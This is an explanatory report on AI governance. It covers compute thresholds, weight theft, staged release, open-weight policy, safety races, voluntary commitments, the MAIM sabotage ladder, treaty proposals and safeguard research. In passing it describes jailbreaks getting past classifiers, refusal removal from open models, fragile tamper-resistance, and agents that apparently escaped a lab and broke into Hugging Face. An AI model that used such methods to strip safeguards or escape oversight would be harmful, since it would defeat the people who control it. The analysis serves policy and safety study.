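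The threshold suits a rule about training large models. Running at 40% of their top speed, 750 H100s would need about 13 months to perform 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. They would need more than ten years to reach the 10²⁶ in California's law. But a gang that rents 16 chips to run a model somebody else has trained uses only about 2% of the threshold. The rule also applies based on where a customer has its headquarters, regardless of what it plans to do. To stop the gang, cloud companies would have to verify much smaller customers and look for signs of crime, which would somewhat reduce everyone else's privacy.

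### Protecting the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's supervision. Filters and monitoring usually run as separate software on the developer's computers, so they don't cover the stolen copy. The thief can then train the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) for the research organisation RAND, identifies 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing an employee to breaking into the servers. It sets out five levels of security. The lowest should stop amateurs, and the highest should withstand a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. The researchers did not think that any developer could reach the highest level yet. A company can therefore protect its weights well against ordinary criminals and still lose them to a foreign intelligence service. Since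 the Hugging Face break-in, developers also have reason to worry about their own agents, which already work inside the network that a thief would have to enter.

The January 2025 rule required a licence to export the weights of some advanced models. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that officials decided in May 2025 not to enforce it. Its repeal probably makes little difference to theft, since thieves would ignore a licence requirement. The rule would have mattered more for honest companies that wanted to keep copies of their models in foreign data centres, where the weights might be easier to steal.

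Security also can't prevent a rival from copying some of a model's abilities by collecting its answers and training another model on them. To limit this, a developer has to control who uses the model and how heavily.

### Staged release to vetted users

In a staged release, a developer gives people it trusts access to a dangerous capability first, then releases it to everyone else later, perhaps with more safeguards. This is most useful for cybersecurity, where a skill that helps defenders find and repair flaws also helps attackers find and exploit them.

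Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They had to use the model for defensive work, such as finding and repairing flaws in their own code.

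OpenAI restricts access to GPT-6 Astra by feature. In September, after the company classed the model's cyber ability as "Critical", the highest level in its safety framework, Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI plans to widen access and relax the safeguards for approved users through a programme called Daybreak.

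Vetting can admit malicious users and refuse honest ones. Suppose 10,000 people apply, 100 of them are malicious, and the check catches 90% of those but also turns away 5% of honest applicants. Ten malicious people get in, and 495 honest ones are refused. The developer can still monitor the ten and close their accounts, which it couldn't do if they had the weights. Some of the 495 may work for small hospitals or charities that lack the paperwork of a large company but need the help more. Approved users can be dishonest or have their passwords stolen, so monitoring should continue after approval.

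### How much time a restriction buys

A restriction on a closed model loses much of its value once an open-weight model has the same capabilities. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models had trailed closed ones by about four months. If that lag holds for GPT-6 Astra, whose release began on 3 September, a comparable open model would arrive in early January 2027.

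A four-month delay before an open model becomes available helps only if defenders use the time. Suppose a vetted security team finds a flaw in hospital software in the first week, but a hospital takes six months to install the repair. An attacker with the open model then has about two months to exploit the flaw. If the hospital installs the repair in six weeks, it is protected before the attacker gets the model. Governments that rely on staged release should therefore also spend money on getting repairs installed quickly.

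The lag can also hide a large difference in ability. On the Zero Energy range, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while its successor succeeded in every run it completed. An open model one generation behind could trail by only months and still be useless for that attack.

AISI's own estimate of the lag for cyber tasks was four to seven months, but this isn't a reliable guide to other dangers. It rests on only two open models, and another developer's model might be closer or further behind. Cyber tasks are also unusual because a computer can check immediately whether an attack worked, so a developer can train a model on huge numbers of attempts. A computer can't check instructions for making a pathogen that way, and the person following them would also need materials and laboratory skill. The lag for biological weapons could be longer or shorter than for cyber tasks.

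Chip controls might lengthen the lag, because Chinese companies make many of the leading open models, including both of those that AISI tested. As a rough upper guess, suppose a developer lost 24% of its computing power, the share that China is thought to rent abroad. A training run that took three months would then take

3 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 3.9 months.

An extra month is useful but not decisive. The developer might make up the loss with Chinese chips or more efficient methods. It could also lose more if it relied on rented chips more than other companies did.

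### The dispute over open release

Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, so if users find a dangerous ability a month later, the developer can't add a filter or ban an account. The main reason to treat open release differently is that most other decisions about AI are easier to correct.

Supporters of open release argue first that it helps research. Outsiders can look inside an open model and repeat each other's experiments on exactly the same system, which is impossible when a company can change or withdraw the model. For example, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) examined 13 open chat models and found that, in each, refusing harmful requests depended largely on one simple pattern of internal activity. Both supporters and opponents of open release can cite this result, because it improved understanding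 of safeguards and also gave people an inexpensive way to remove them.

Open models also give customers an alternative to a few large companies. A hospital can run one on its own servers, so patients' records stay in the building and no supplier can raise the price or end the service. The four-month lag is good evidence of competition, because buyers have a reasonably close substitute. Staged release also leaves private companies to decide who may have the most powerful tools. Anthropic's partners included some of the richest companies in the world. Choosing them is understandable because their software runs on billions of devices, but it won't reassure people who distrust those companies.

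In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) asked how much an open model adds to the harm people could already do with other tools, such as a search engine. They found the existing research too weak to answer. The US government's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, reached a similar conclusion that year and recommended monitoring open models instead of restricting them.

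That was a fair reading of the evidence in 2024, but the models have changed. The case for limits is now supported by the Zero Energy results, which show what a model without safeguards can do to at least one network that was well defended but unguarded. There is also evidence of actual abuse. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported that offenders were using open image models to make sexual images of children on their own computers, where no company could see what they were doing.

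Neither result justifies restricting all open models. Most can't take over a company's network, and banning them would sacrifice research and competition for little gain in safety. Restrictions make more sense for models that pass a dangerous threshold before others of similar ability are freely available. A developer could first offer such a model through its own service, then release the weights several months later, once it has seen how people misuse the model and defenders have had time to prepare. Meanwhile, researchers could work with the weights under supervision.

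Such a delay keeps the weights from honest users for a few months, while a mistaken release can't be undone. But a country can impose the delay only on developers under its jurisdiction. If a company elsewhere publishes the weights of an equally capable model in the meantime, the rest of the delay protects nobody.

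## Competition between companies and between states

A developer that holds back a dangerous model may lose customers to a rival that releases one, and the delay may not make the public any safer. Developers may therefore drop their safeguards even when all of them would prefer that everyone kept them.

### A game between two developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to keep a costly safeguard or skip it, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second, in arbitrary units.

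| | B keeps the safeguard | B skips it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the safeguard** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A skips it** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps its safeguard, A gets 3 by keeping its own and 4 by skipping it. If B skips its safeguard, A gets 1 by keeping its own and 2 by skipping it. A does better by skipping in both cases, and the same is true for B. Both therefore skip and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping their safeguards. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

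Suppose a developer that skips the safeguard expects a penalty of p. If the rival keeps the safeguard, skipping it gives 4 − p and keeping it gives 3. If the rival also skips it, skipping gives 2 − p and keeping gives 1. Keeping the safeguard is therefore the better choice in both cases if p is greater than 1. A fine of 12 units with a 10% chance of being caught would be enough, since the expected penalty is 1.2.

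Both developers then keep their safeguards, earn 3 each and pay no fines. They are better off than without the law, so a company can sincerely ask for regulation that it would never follow alone. But the penalty has to apply to both. If it applies only to A, then A keeps its safeguards, B skips them, and A gets 1 instead of the 2 it would have had with no law.

Developers can sometimes cooperate without a regulator, because they release new models again and again. Suppose each keeps its safeguards until the other skips, and then skips forever. A developer that cheats gains 1 unit now and loses 1 unit in every later round. If each round is worth a fraction d of the one before, cheating doesn't pay as long as

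d ÷ (1 − d) > 1, or d > 0.5.

If the rival takes two rounds to notice, the cheater gains for longer and d must exceed about 0.71. Outside inspection therefore helps even when nobody can impose a fine. Cooperation is hardest when a developer thinks the next model will decide the race, because it then expects few later rounds of cooperation to lose. Tan's model of preemption describes such a contest.

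The payoffs can also change. If hospitals and banks refused to buy from a developer with poor safeguards, a developer that skipped them alone might get a payoff of only 2.5. Each developer would then want to keep its safeguards as long as it trusted the other to do the same. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes Anthropic's original strategy similarly, as a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety, though he now thinks this isn't enough.

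### Promises with an exit

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits they had set. Some frameworks let the developer relax its safeguards if a rival does.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Earlier versions of Anthropic's framework contained a similar exception.

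In the game, such a clause could deter a rival. If A will skip whenever B does, and B knows it, B can choose only between 3 and 2 and cannot get 4. This works only if B watches A closely and cares how A responds. A company that has barely thought about safeguards won't be deterred by the possibility that others will drop theirs, and the clause then lets the least careful company lower everybody's standards.

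The test of overall risk is also weaker than it looks. Suppose a rival's release creates a 10% chance of a serious attack, and each further developer that relaxes its safeguards adds two percentage points. Each can call its own contribution small, but once five have relaxed their safeguards, the chance has doubled to 20%.

Anthropic went further on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of its framework took effect. The company had promised since 2023 to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. In version 3.0 it dropped that promise, and it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

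Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping alone wouldn't help anyone. Anthropic also thought that one company could not by itself meet some of the strictest standards, such as protecting model weights from the most capable states. It therefore separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

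This reasoning closely follows the game, in which a developer that keeps its safeguards while its rival skips them gets the worst payoff. Promising to accept that payoff goes against the developer's interests, but critics could reply that a pledge matters most when it does. A promise to pause only with a comfortable lead requires little of a company in a close race. Chris Painter of the evaluation group METR worried that danger could rise gradually without a single moment that set off an alarm. A fixed commitment to pause supplied such a moment, at least on paper.

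### How well companies keep voluntary commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight promises they made to the Biden administration in 2023. The researchers turned each promise into specific questions and looked for evidence in what the companies published. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, with an average of 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

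A zero here means the researchers found no public evidence. A company may protect its weights well and keep quiet about it, partly to avoid helping thieves. But a rival deciding whether to keep its own promises can't respond to security measures it doesn't know about.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored 12 frameworks, in which companies set out their safety promises, against 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risks. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 frameworks would have scored 52%, so companies could improve substantially without new ideas. Almost none of the companies specified the capability level at which they would pause development.

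The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked a panel of experts to grade eight companies in December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI received the best overall grade, a C+. No company scored above a D for its plans to control AI more capable than people. The grades depend on the panel's opinions, and the institute is an advocate, but the ranking broadly agrees with the other studies about which companies disclose more.

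All of these results predate the incidents of summer 2026, and companies have changed their policies since. The studies are good evidence that voluntary promises vary widely and are often hard to check, but we can't learn from them how companies would have behaved if they had promised nothing.

### The calls to slow down together

In a 2026 open letter, employees of AI companies called for a joint slowdown. The letter put pressure on their employers but did not bind them. In September Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed more specific measures: outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, which it could bring in alone, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

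Under that commitment, Anthropic agreed in October to an independent assessment by METR, which reported in November that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Outsiders can use such findings to judge whether the race is accelerating.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pre-training, the long first stage of building a model, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company said that no incident had prompted the delay. He also said that Anthropic had moved staff to security work, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that smaller-scale research continued during the delay and will make up some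 of the lost time.

The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, Anthropic gave up about half of it. Its revised framework did not require the delay, so it is evidence that a developer can slow down without a pledge, though rivals could not have counted on it in advance.

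As a second step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. This is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better successors, which then do the same. The blogger Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, thought that even two weeks would prevent an unreviewed runaway loop.

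The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the offer hopelessly small. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Anthropic has offered to slow from 90 km/h to 85 when it ought to stop. He supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off. If Anthropic waited 14 days after each, the waits would add up to

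6 × 14 = 84 days.

Amodei wants Congress to require every developer to wait much longer, 60 to 90 days, which would add 12 to 18 months over the same six generations. Even that would only delay a loss of control unless researchers used the time to make the next model safer. Anthropic's two-week wait may not slow it at all if its ordinary tests already take that long. Anthropic also designed the experiment for itself and decides which models count as advancing the frontier.

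A few hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far a superintelligence (an AI far better than people at almost every mental task) may exceed human abilities. The limits would change as safety techniques improved. Enforcing them would require finding a way to measure how far an AI exceeds those abilities. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI also wants common standards, so that companies that take longer to test don't lose out to faster ones. OpenAI said that its own pause in September had put it at a competitive disadvantage. The game predicts both this disadvantage and OpenAI's request for common standards.

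Amodei also wants Congress to require risk assessments and to let the government halt development of any model too powerful to contain. Companies can also safely follow a delay that Congress imposes on all of them, whereas competition authorities tend to suspect any private agreement between rivals to delay their products, even one with a good purpose.

### The White House accord

The accord that six technology companies signed with President Trump on 29 September provides for oversight but doesn't slow the companies down. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), they agreed to internal controls that track what their models can do, internal teams to run those controls, independent outside auditors, and an independent committee to supervise the teams. Trump called the accord morally binding. In October he created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director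 of national intelligence, to coordinate the federal government's work on AI.

The companies and officials met on 3 December and set dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports:

- By 31 December 2026, each company should form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. These should include checks that models don't enter computer systems in unexpected ways.
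- By 31 January 2027, each company should have minimum internal standards for the controls. It will also "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

The accord's deadlines make it easier to check, because a journalist can ask in January who the auditor is. But the minimum standards are internal to each company, and the accord sets no penalty for missing a deadline or failing an audit. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported when the accord was signed that the White House was considering giving the commitments legal force.

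The accord could still acquire some legal weight without Congress. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments can shape what people expect of a reasonable company, including one that never signed. If most large developers hire outside auditors, a claimant in a negligence case can ask why the defendant did not. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a company can be negligent even if it took the same precautions as the rest of its industry, and its defense would be weaker still if it took fewer.

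None of this binds companies in China. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that several Chinese advisers rejected the American calls for a slowdown at a forum in Hong Kong after the November essays. Gao Wen, who sits on a national AI advisory committee, wanted restrictions only on systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute on AI strategy, proposed safety standards and mandatory incident reporting like those in civil aviation. The advisers favoured working with the United States on safety, so their disagreement with Amodei is mostly about the pace of development.

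### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

No court or regulator can fine a state for racing ahead in AI development. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rival states can penalize it themselves. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang has since become Meta's chief AI officer. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear standoff of mutual assured destruction.

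"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that if one state tries to build a superintelligence and loses control of it, every state is in danger, and if it keeps control, it may be able to dominate the others. Its rivals have a strong motive to disable the project in either case. A state that expects this has less reason to start, because it would pay for the project without gaining the advantage it wanted. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the paper's name for this situation, therefore works mainly through deterrence by denial.

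The threatened responses form a ladder:

1. **Espionage.** Spies break into a developer's messages, staff phones and buildings.
2. **Covert sabotage.** Insiders or hackers corrupt the training data or weights, or make chips fail more often, so that the finished model disappoints.
3. **Overt cyberattack.** Attackers delete code or disable the cooling and power of a data centre.
4. **Physical attack.** Missiles or other weapons hit data centres or their power plants.
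5. **Wider hostilities.** States attack many data centres or threaten things unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the fourth step is probably unnecessary. They model the second step on Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges while hiding the cause.

The threat can deter only if a state can detect a dangerous project in time and disable it. Its rival must also know in advance which projects will provoke a response, and believe that the response will come. Hendrycks and colleagues add that data centres must remain vulnerable. They compare this with the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences, so that neither could attack without fear of retaliation. Burying a data centre would make it harder to hit, but they estimate that construction would take three to five times as long, that total spending could reach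 several hundred billion dollars, and that the site would still be vulnerable to hackers and insiders.

They also want to keep large numbers of chips away from reckless regimes, because the threat works only on leaders who weigh consequences. Large data centres should be far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people.

### Would the threat work?

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) questions whether states can see enough of each other's AI progress for deterrence to work. Satellites can spot a large data centre but not a better training method. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 surprised many Americans who had judged China's progress by its supply of chips.

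False alarms are dangerous too. Suppose a country has 50 large data centres, two of which run destabilising projects. If a rival's spies flag 90% of the dangerous centres and 10% of the other 48, they will flag an average of 1.8 dangerous centres and 4.8 harmless ones. A state that acted on every flag would therefore sabotage nearly three harmless data centres for each dangerous one.

Hendrycks and colleagues are optimistic about espionage, and write that an unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. They also expect the threat of sabotage to push states towards inspections, since a state that lets inspectors in is less likely to have a data centre sabotaged by mistake. They suggest that AI systems could eventually inspect a site and report only whether it complied, without revealing its secrets. Inspections are a sensible way to avoid mistaken attacks,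 but they require a good deal of cooperation between states that are threatening each other.

A second difficulty is deciding what threshold should trigger a response, because AI improves in many small steps, whereas a nuclear launch is an unmistakable event. Hendrycks and colleagues are most concerned about an "intelligence recursion", in which a large population of AI systems designs the next generation by itself. They consider an acceleration as high as tenfold, which would compress ten years of progress into one. METR has found a nearly twofold acceleration at Anthropic, with people still in charge. Neither Washington nor Beijing has said at what point between twofold and tenfold it would act, or how it would measure the acceleration. A vague threshold may make a cautious state stop early, but it can also lead a confident one to cross it by accident.

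MAIM also risks escalation. A government whose data centre is destroyed may retaliate, and its rival can't be sure in advance how severely. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of striking first at a project that has not yet harmed anyone. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr question the comparison with nuclear weapons in RAND's *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025).

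*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that states escalate gradually, explain the escalation ladder to each other beforehand, and improve their cyberattacks so that they never need missiles. Training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, so a covert attack may cause little diplomatic trouble. But covert sabotage warns a rival government only if that government eventually works out what happened. If its engineers blame the failure on faulty chips, the sabotage can still delay the project, but the government learns nothing about the attacker's resolve and tries again.

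Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered their critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), partly by arguing that the alternatives are worse. *Superintelligence Strategy* rejects a voluntary moratorium because armies want the capabilities it would forbid, and because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. It rejects an American crash programme because China could detect it by satellite and would not wait for it to succeed. These are serious problems, but they don't make sabotage safe. MAIM seems more convincing as a description of what frightened states might do than as a plan anyone should rely on.

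### A treaty to stop

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose the kind of agreement that Hendrycks and colleagues consider toothless. The institute has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers knew how to build it safely, possibly for decades.

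The draft limits how much computation anyone may use to train a model:

| Computing operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

The ban would begin at a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk and a hundredth of the level in California's law. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The treaty would therefore forbid new training runs as large as those that produced models already in use, though people could keep using those models.

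To check compliance, the coalition would first find the world's AI chips, using sales records, compulsory reports, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and spies. It would then track new chips as they left the few factories that can make them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored site. Inspectors at those sites would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Inspectors would at first need to be there in person, but tamper-resistant features on the chips might later do some of the checking.

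The limit of 16 chips fits the ban reasonably well, because 16 H100s running at 40% of their top speed would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. But they would pass 10²² in less than three weeks, so a small group could do without permission what requires approval under the treaty.

A limit on computation also weakens as training methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a run of 10²⁴ operations three years from now would achieve what takes 27 times as many today. The draft therefore also restricts research on better training methods. This is the hardest part to enforce, because research that a mathematician can do at home is harder for inspectors to detect than chips. Scher and colleagues point to existing restrictions on nuclear and chemical weapons research, but the comparison is limited because those fields have fewer researchers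 and fewer peaceful uses.

They suggest first offering benefits, such as access to AI infrastructure, to countries that stay outside, and then imposing economic sanctions. They believe that a determined coalition could "sufficiently suppress" other development. Suppressing development in a well-armed state that refused to stop could closely resemble the upper steps of the MAIM ladder.

| | MAIM | The draft treaty |
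|---|---|---|
| What provokes a response | A project that rivals judge destabilising | Training above the limit, banned research or hidden chips |
| How others find out | Espionage, with inspections if states agree to them | Chip tracking, inspectors and intelligence agencies |
| What follows | Sabotage, rising to force | Sanctions, and suppression if they fail |
| Agreement needed first | None, though shared rules would make it safer | A deal between the United States and China |
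| Main danger | A mistaken or escalating attack | Secret research, or a coalition that never forms |

Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would give up useful AI, end the American lead, impose costs on industry, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and create some opportunities for authoritarian governments. They think these drawbacks are justified because many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%. Someone who thinks the chance is one in 100,000 would reasonably reject the plan. Much of the dispute over the treaty is about this probability, which no experiment can settle.

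They have a better answer to the objection that states would cheat. Frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and those are easier to find than a secret laboratory. But they concede that a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that the political will for a treaty doesn't exist yet.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

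The US and Chinese governments talk about AI, but they have not agreed to limit its development. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks. In September 2026 they held the first AI dialogue within their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit later that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the next round to include shared testing methods.

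Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that a human must take part in any decision to launch a major military operation. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the written statements after the talks included no such agreement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* says the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions keeping AI under human control but no military limits. It adds that Xi and Joe Biden agreed in 2024 to keep decisions on nuclear weapons in human hands.

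TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained what counts as a major operation or how anyone would check compliance. A commander who approves a list of 500 targets in a minute might satisfy the rule as Bessent described it. For now the agreement is a shared statement of intent, and neither side could prove that the other had broken it.

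UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that China and the United States had confirmed the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November. A treaty halting AI development still looks remote. VOA quotes Trump opposing "any form of globalist regulation", and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent wants American laboratories to keep their lead and is tightening China's access to chips.

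The incident channel is more modest and could be useful sooner. After Hugging Face disclosed the July attack, OpenAI took four days to conclude that its own agents were probably responsible. If escaped agents from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese data centre, the Chinese government might take it for sabotage, and four days would be a long time to wait for an explanation. A direct line would let the American government admit the mistake early, if the laboratory had noticed the break-in and reported it.

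## How governance and technical work depend on each other

Many rules depend on technical tools, just as the incident channel between Washington and Beijing depends on laboratories' monitoring. The EU can't show that an image filter is inadequate unless someone can measure how often it fails. Inspectors enforcing a limit on training must be able to tell training apart from ordinary use. Technical work also needs governance, because a company can have a good safeguard and leave it switched off.

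### The tools that regulators need

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) defines technical AI governance as technical analysis and tools that help people govern AI. The paper separates this work from alignment because it doesn't aim to make a model itself safer. Technical governance work can show officials that they need a rule, help them choose between rules, or make a rule enforceable. For example, a reliable test that works without access to a model's internals would let outside auditors check more companies.

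Many of these tools don't exist yet or are easy to evade. A cloud company might recognise a large training run from its chips' activity, without reading the customer's data. But a customer can split the run between several accounts or providers to hide it. Reuel and colleagues also warn that governments could use chip-monitoring tools to spy on people who use chips legitimately.

Tests of dangerous capability have a different weakness, which is that they can miss things a model is able to do. Evaluators who get a model to break into a test network know that it can, but if they fail, they may just have used poor prompts or too little computing power. Reuel and colleagues describe the assessment of some AI systems as still more an art than a science, and they list finding a test's blind spots as an unsolved problem. Regulators should therefore put more trust in a test that finds a dangerous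 capability than in one that doesn't.

OpenAI's proposed limits on superintelligence also need a measure that every developer can use. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company suggested perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and a lower score means better predictions. A model that gives each correct piece a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. Perplexity takes little computation to measure, but the result depends on the text that testers choose. Further training can also make a model much better at hacking without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so perplexity alone would miss some dangerous models.

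Even good safety tests need an institution with the capacity to run them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) commented on a proposal to make developers submit new models to CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, before release. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and developers could release a model without its assessment if CAISI missed the deadline. The requirement would therefore bind developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and equipment to test their models on time.

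### How well misuse safeguards hold, and what they cost

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested filters that Anthropic had built to screen both users' requests and a model's answers. Of 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded without the filters and 4.4% succeeded with them. In a later public challenge, 339 people tried to get past the filters on a demonstration system, and four passed every level.

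The filters added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model, and the model refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. On a service with 100 million requests a day, that would be 380,000 more refusals. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a design in which a simple filter checks everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a filter that uses more computing. This design needed a fortieth of the computing of a comparable filter that checked everything in full, and it refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, or 50,000 of those 100 million requests. These are the company's own measurements, and they apply only to the topics its filters covered.

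The UK's AI Security Institute found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, though this was getting harder (*Frontier AI Trends Report*, 2025). Its experts needed about ten minutes to defeat one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to defeat those of a model released six months later. The added difficulty will stop many amateurs, though not a determined expert, and it gives the developer more time to notice an attempt.

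Engineers who make a safeguard cheaper also tighten the legal standard for developers, without any new legislation. Under Hand's formula, a developer might have justified leaving out a filter that added almost a quarter to its computing bill, but the same excuse is much weaker when the filter adds only a small fraction of that amount.

Proving that a safeguard works also takes a lot of testing. To be 95% confident that fewer than one attack in 1,000 succeeds, a tester needs to try about 3,000 attacks and see none succeed. The result applies only to attacks like the ones the tester tried.

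The main drawback of safeguards during training is delay. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the company's new safety requirements slow its releases. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* adds that containing more autonomous models may take a lot of computing power. A developer that accepts these burdens while its rivals don't is in the position of the careful company in the prisoner's dilemma.

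### Safeguards that survive on an open-weight model

An open-weight model's protection has to be in its weights. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) cites a study in which researchers largely removed ordinary refusals from large language models using consumer-grade computers and a few hundred dollars.

Researchers have tried to make the refusals harder to remove. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues reported a training method whose protection survived hundreds of steps of further training by an attacker. Later that year, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, by Qi, Wei and colleagues, showed that small changes to the test could make such protection fail. A regulator who accepted the first result as proof would have approved a weak safeguard.

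Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data looks more promising. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models still lacked most of that knowledge after attackers had trained them on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training and did no measurable harm to unrelated abilities. However, a model can still use dangerous information that somebody puts in the prompt. Filtering would also be harder to apply to hacking, which uses much of the same knowledge as ordinary programming.

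This research could help settle what the EU's nudifier ban means by "significant technical modification". If testers published how much time and money it takes to strip the safeguards from each open model, a regulator could set a minimum. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of stronger safeguards for irreversible release among ten gaps in the UK's approach.

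### When alignment work backfires

Guest and colleagues strongly support alignment research, but they describe four ways it could make a large accident or serious misuse more likely. They worry most about the **relative progress problem**, in which alignment work speeds up capabilities more than it improves safety.

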